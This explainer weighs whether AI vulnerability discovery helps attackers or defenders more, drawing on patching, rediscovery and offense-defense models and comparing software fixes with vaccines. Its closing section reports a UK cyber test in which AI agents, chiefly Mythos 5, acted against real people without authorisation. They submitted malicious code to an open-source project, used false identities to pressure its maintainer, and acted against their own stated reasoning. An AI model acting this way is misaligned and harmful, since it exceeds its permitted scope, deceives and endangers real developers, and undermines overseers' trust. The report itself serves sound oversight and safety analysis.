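Attackers can run the same kinds of models as defenders, so it is unclear which side gains more as the models improve. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments from the literature on AI and cyber conflict that attackers will benefit more and nine that defenders will. For software flaws, the answer depends mainly on whether defenders can remove flaws faster than programmers add them, and on how many of the removed flaws attackers would have found.

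### The case for each side

Defenders have better access than attackers because a developer has the source code before anyone else and can scan each change before releasing it. A flaw fixed before release never exposes a user, and nobody has to install a patch. Optimists also point out that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one for good. In May 2026 Anthropic predicted that models like Mythos would eventually let developers catch flaws before release and make hacking far less common, though it expected a risky period first, while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. The optimists' best example is Mozilla, which kept up with repairs when Mythos Preview found many more flaws in Firefox.

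Pessimists reply that a defender has to find nearly every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If a program has 100 flaws and its developers fix 95, an attacker with an independent 30% chance of finding each of the other five has an 83% chance of finding at least one. Better scanning of new code also doesn't fix old devices, so a manufacturer can ship a flawless new printer while thousands of its older ones still contain a faulty library.

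Coding models could also add flaws faster by producing more code. Suppose developers add 10 flaws to a program each year and remove a quarter of the existing ones. The total settles at 40, where the 10 flaws removed each year match the 10 added. If coding models double the amount of new code, and each line is as likely to be wrong as before, the total rises to 80. If developers also scan every change and catch 90% of the mistakes before release, only two new flaws a year reach users, and the total falls to 8. More code is mainly a danger where nobody checks it, or where the scanner misses the same mistakes the coding model tends to make.

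### Does finding flaws use them up?

If defenders are using up a limited supply of flaws, people should find fewer of them as a program ages. Rescorla tested this in the mid-2000s in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, using a US government database of vulnerabilities. For four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, Rescorla found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery. Grouping flaws by the year they first appeared showed a clear decline for only one of four years.

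Combining all 1,391 usable records did show a decline, but this method exaggerates it because programs released late in the study could not yet have old flaws. Rescorla puts the half-life, the time in which people find half of the remaining flaws, at about 2.5 years in one passage and 3.5 in another. The fitted curve implies 2.8 years, or a 22% chance that somebody finds a given flaw within a year. This was the most favorable estimate for defenders, and the data were also consistent with no depletion.

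Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found a more hopeful result for the operating system OpenBSD. They followed its code through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence that its security was improving, although 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there since before the study began. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

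These findings can be consistent with Rescorla's, since a project that audits its code carefully may run out of flaws to find while a typical one does not. A falling number of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

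Results from 2026 suggest that earlier searches had found most of the flaws their methods could detect but missed many others. OpenBSD and Firefox both seemed to be getting safer up to 2020. Then Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and Mozilla went from 22 confirmed vulnerabilities with one Claude model to 271 with the next. A program has a finite number of flaws at any moment, but nobody knows how many, and a better tool can find flaws that earlier ones missed. Mozilla's 271 repairs therefore do not show that Firefox is nearly free of flaws. A better test would be to count the flaws a still stronger model finds in the repaired code.

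### How often two people find the same flaw

A fix prevents attacks only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) used a private collection of about 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 to estimate how often two parties find the same one. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had found about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years. The true rate may have been higher, because RAND could recognize a shared discovery only if the flaw became public, and would have missed one that an intelligence service kept secret.

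*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, gives a competing estimate. In its dataset, 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities were found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android, the rate reached 20% after 90 days. One likely reason for the difference is that many people search popular products such as Android and report what they find, while a flaw worth keeping secret is probably harder to find.

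Rescorla's paper includes a simple calculation that shows why this rate matters. Suppose a defender finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing a patch leads to attacks on machines that have not installed it, with a total cost of *C*pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing if no attacker ever finds the flaw. If one does, users first suffer secret attacks, at a cost of *C*priv, and then the same public attacks once somebody notices and a patch comes out. If *p* is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, publishing a patch reduces the expected harm only if:

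*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

The table applies this to 1,000 flaws, treating everyone who rediscovers one as an attacker, which favors publishing patches.

| Rate of rediscovery | Flaws that others would have found | Patching pays off if secret attacks cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, one year) | 57 | 16.5 times as much as public ones |
| 20% (Schneier's upper estimate, one year) | 200 | 4 times as much |
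| 40% (RAND, 14 years) | 400 | 1.5 times as much |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 900 | one-ninth as much |

At RAND's one-year rate, 943 of the 1,000 fixes prevent no attacks during that year, but attackers can learn where to look from every published patch. Each fix takes the defender the same amount of work, so a low rate makes the average fix worth much less.

However, the calculation applies only if the patch itself exposes users. A developer who fixes a flaw before release avoids nearly all of *C*pub, so the fix is worthwhile even if rediscovery is rare. The same is true of an online service whose owner runs the only copy. Rescorla also notes that faster patching lowers *C*pub and strengthens the case for disclosure.

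Both estimates come from a time when people searched with many different methods. If thousands of people now give the same code to the same few models, they will probably find the same flaws more often. Without a current rate, it is unclear where the flaws of 2026 belong in the table.

### More searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens if attackers and defenders both search harder. Their model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that each unit of effort finds one more flaw until none remain. If a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, the expected number that only the attacker knows is:

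zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The last part of the formula, (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*, is the share of flaws that the defender missed. Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender has missed 90% of them, so the attacker can expect nine zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which an attacker can walk around until it covers the whole border.

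Automation could also make the two sides' discoveries overlap. If both use the same tool and find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has no zero-days, however much effort they put in. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding uncertain. They expected defenders to win in the long run if their tools could find a large majority of flaws and keep ahead of new ones.

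This model's weakness in 2026 is that it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, even if nobody has fixed it. One way to adapt the model is to multiply *D* by the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix. The next table shows how many unpatched flaws the attacker then knows, again for a program with 100 flaws. The 12% is the share of Anthropic's reports with a known patch in early November, and the 56% is the share fixed in GitHub's pilot.

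| Flaws that each side finds | Defenders fix 100% of their finds | Defenders fix 56% | Defenders fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 36 | 47 |
| 75 | 19 | 44 | 68 |
| 100 | 0 | 44 | 88 |

If defenders fix everything, the attacker's total peaks at 25 and then falls to zero. If they fix 56%, it hardly falls, and if they fix 12%, it keeps rising. In this version of the model, more searching eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find. The 12% and 56% figures reflect one point in time and will probably rise as maintainers work through their reports, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast. It does suggest that the same searches can help Mozilla, which fixed what it found, but would hurt a project without spare maintainers.

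### Writing patches faster changes little

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, modeled the search for flaws and the race to patch them separately. In their search model, the rate of discovery falls over time:

flaws found per week = *c* ÷ *t*^*k*

Here *t* is the number of weeks since the search began, *c* sets the initial rate of discovery, and *k* sets how quickly that rate falls. Lohn and Jackson draw on earlier studies to take *k* as about 3 for simple fuzzing and 0.4 for a large group of people. The model limits the total number of flaws a search can find, however long it runs, if *k* is above 1, but not if *k* is below 1.

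Suppose a fuzzer and a group of people are each finding 100 flaws a week at the end of the first week. From then on, the fuzzer finds about 50 more in total, three-quarters of them in the second week. The people find about 500 more by week 10 and almost 2,500 by week 100. Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools that only search faster help defenders, because before releasing software, defenders can find all the flaws such tools can detect. More creative tools might do harm, because they could keep finding flaws long after release, giving attackers more to use and defenders more to repair.

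The language models of 2026 behave more like the people in this example, since they found flaws in code that fuzzers had tested for years. The resulting backlog is much like the flood that Lohn and Jackson feared. But the flaws exist whether or not defenders find them, so once attackers have creative tools too, defenders who refuse to use such tools leave the flaws for attackers to find.

Lohn and Jackson's model of the race begins when a flaw becomes public. It assumes, again from earlier studies, that about 80% of flaws already have a patch by then and that half have an exploit within 50 days. Installation is slower: after 100 days, only about half of all machines have patches for half of the flaws. Lohn and Jackson then change the delays and calculate how many computers are still exposed on day 100:

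| Change | Exposed computers on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Developers write every patch instantly | about 20% fewer |
| Attackers write every exploit instantly | 60% more |
| Both | 30% more |
| Owners install patches five times faster | "400 percent" fewer |

The last figure cannot be literal, because exposure cannot fall by more than 100%. Lohn and Jackson may mean that exposure would otherwise have been five times as high, which would be a fall of 80%. Their figures for peak exposure show the same pattern without this problem. Instant patches lower the peak by about 13%, and faster installation lowers it by about 25%. Instant exploits matter mainly for flaws that have no patch when they become public.

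Lohn and Jackson found in 2022 that if AI speeds up the writing of patches and exploits equally, attackers gain, because defenders still have to install the patches. This result has held up well, as organizations still needed weeks to install fixes in 2026. The assumption that it takes 50 days for half of all exploits to appear now looks too slow, so the cases with instant exploits are more realistic than they were in 2022. Lohn and Jackson suggest that AI could also help by testing patches more thoroughly, so that system owners feel safe installing them sooner.

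### Schneier's doubts, and which targets to protect

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a short June post on Schneier on Security, Schneier welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but complained that almost none had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. The complaint about patching was fair, but the one about trust is now somewhat weaker because outsiders can compare Anthropic's totals with its public ledger.

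Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch AI's review found no public evidence that settles the question. The question also matters less than the complaint about patches, because even a model much better at finding flaws would not have removed the backlog.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy publication, recommends that policymakers identify especially vulnerable targets in particular situations rather than ask whether attackers or defenders win overall. This advice fits the evidence from software. A browser's maker controls both the code and the updates, so finding flaws faster can make users safer within days. A clinic with an unsupported scanner gains nothing from faster discovery, and may become less safe if attackers learn the old model's weaknesses from a patch for a newer one. Public money for defense would probably do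 more good in the clinic, where it could pay to replace the scanner or separate it from the network.

### What carries over to engineered disease

Some other defenses share the advantages of software. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank in the Glasswing program stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank controlled the payment and could have released it later if the suspicion had been wrong. A vaccine against an engineered disease would be very different:

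| | Software patch | Block on a payment | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making copies | Costs almost nothing | Costs almost nothing | Factories must produce every dose |
| Safe testing | On a copy, often within minutes | On records of past payments | On volunteers, usually for months |
| Reversal | Owner can often restore the old version | Bank releases the payment | Nobody can take back an injection |
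| Delivery | Central for browsers, manual for many devices | Bank applies it centrally | Staff reach people one at a time |
| Cost of an error | A crash or a new flaw | A late payment | Injury to healthy people |

In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US government settled on a Covid-19 vaccine design two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later, after trials on tens of thousands of people, and most of the world waited longer for doses. An AI that designed the same vaccine in an hour would have saved less than two days. As with software, most of the delay came after the remedy was designed, but a vaccine takes much longer to test.

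Haste is also most dangerous during testing. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that did not occur, and ended the program after some recipients developed a rare nerve disorder. CrowdStrike's faulty update also did harm, but nearly every machine was working again within days.

AI is also easier to train for software than for biology. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that developers can easily generate useful data through normal operations, experiments or programs that play against themselves. Feedback is much slower in biology because many experiments have to wait for living cells to grow.

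Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, other threats might come to favor defenders only if defenders can cover nearly every route of attack and covering a route actually stops the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for missiles. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, about 9% of the missiles get through. That is roughly one missile in an attack of ten and nine in an attack of a hundred, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors in the larger attack.

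Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but the same conditions look hard to meet there. A developer can search all of a program's code, whereas nobody can list every disease an attacker might create. A contagious disease can also spread from a few cases, so stopping most attacks is not enough. Measures that work against many diseases avoid part of this problem. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of many airborne infections before anybody has identified them, much as automated containment can limit an intrusion through an unknown flaw. However, somebody has to install the equipment in each building. Companies that make DNA to order are closer to a central update channel, because one company that screens its orders can protect people who have done nothing themselves.

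*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) begins with an imagined exchange in which one person warns that AI will help people make biological weapons and another replies that AI will make vaccines. Tabarrok finds the historical record reassuring, partly because a long-run graph of deaths in conflict shows no clear trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure this balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to attack. Deaths could therefore stay level even as attacks became easier. Experience with software gives another reason not to rely on vaccines alone. Even if an attacker's AI and a defender's AI worked equally fast, the defender would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine.

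### When the defender attacks

Drexler worried that the owners of active shields might use them for attack. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic had released to approved defenders attacked real people without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing at the time how well models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

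AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

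The test's design contributed to the rule-breaking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made success within the rules appear impossible, but the model also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed. A repair tool would normally run with its safeguards on and would not be assigned an attack. The rate of nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often such a tool would break its rules.

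Mythos 5's stated reasoning did not reliably predict its actions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's judgment that GitHub was probably real, yet the agent apparently still treated the developers there as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it would say that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models, so asking a repair agent whether its patch is safe would be a weak check whichever model it used.

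Any automatic repair system has to propose changes to code, and Mythos 5 misused that ability. The usual automatic checks on a patch look for accidental mistakes, and malicious code can pass them. A maintainer's review is therefore also a defense against deliberate harm, and a project that merges patches automatically loses that defense. A second model can help with the review, but it may not be independent of the first. In AISI's test, one agent left instructions and accounts in public, and later agents found and used them.

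A project can limit the danger by keeping a repair agent off the open internet and giving it only the code and a machine for testing. Only a human should be able to approve and release its patches. AISI likewise advises designing tests so that containment does not depend on the model obeying its limits. Isolation hinders a repair agent little, because most patches require no outside access. Human approval is a greater burden, because maintainers are already short of time and an attacker's agent can act without approval.
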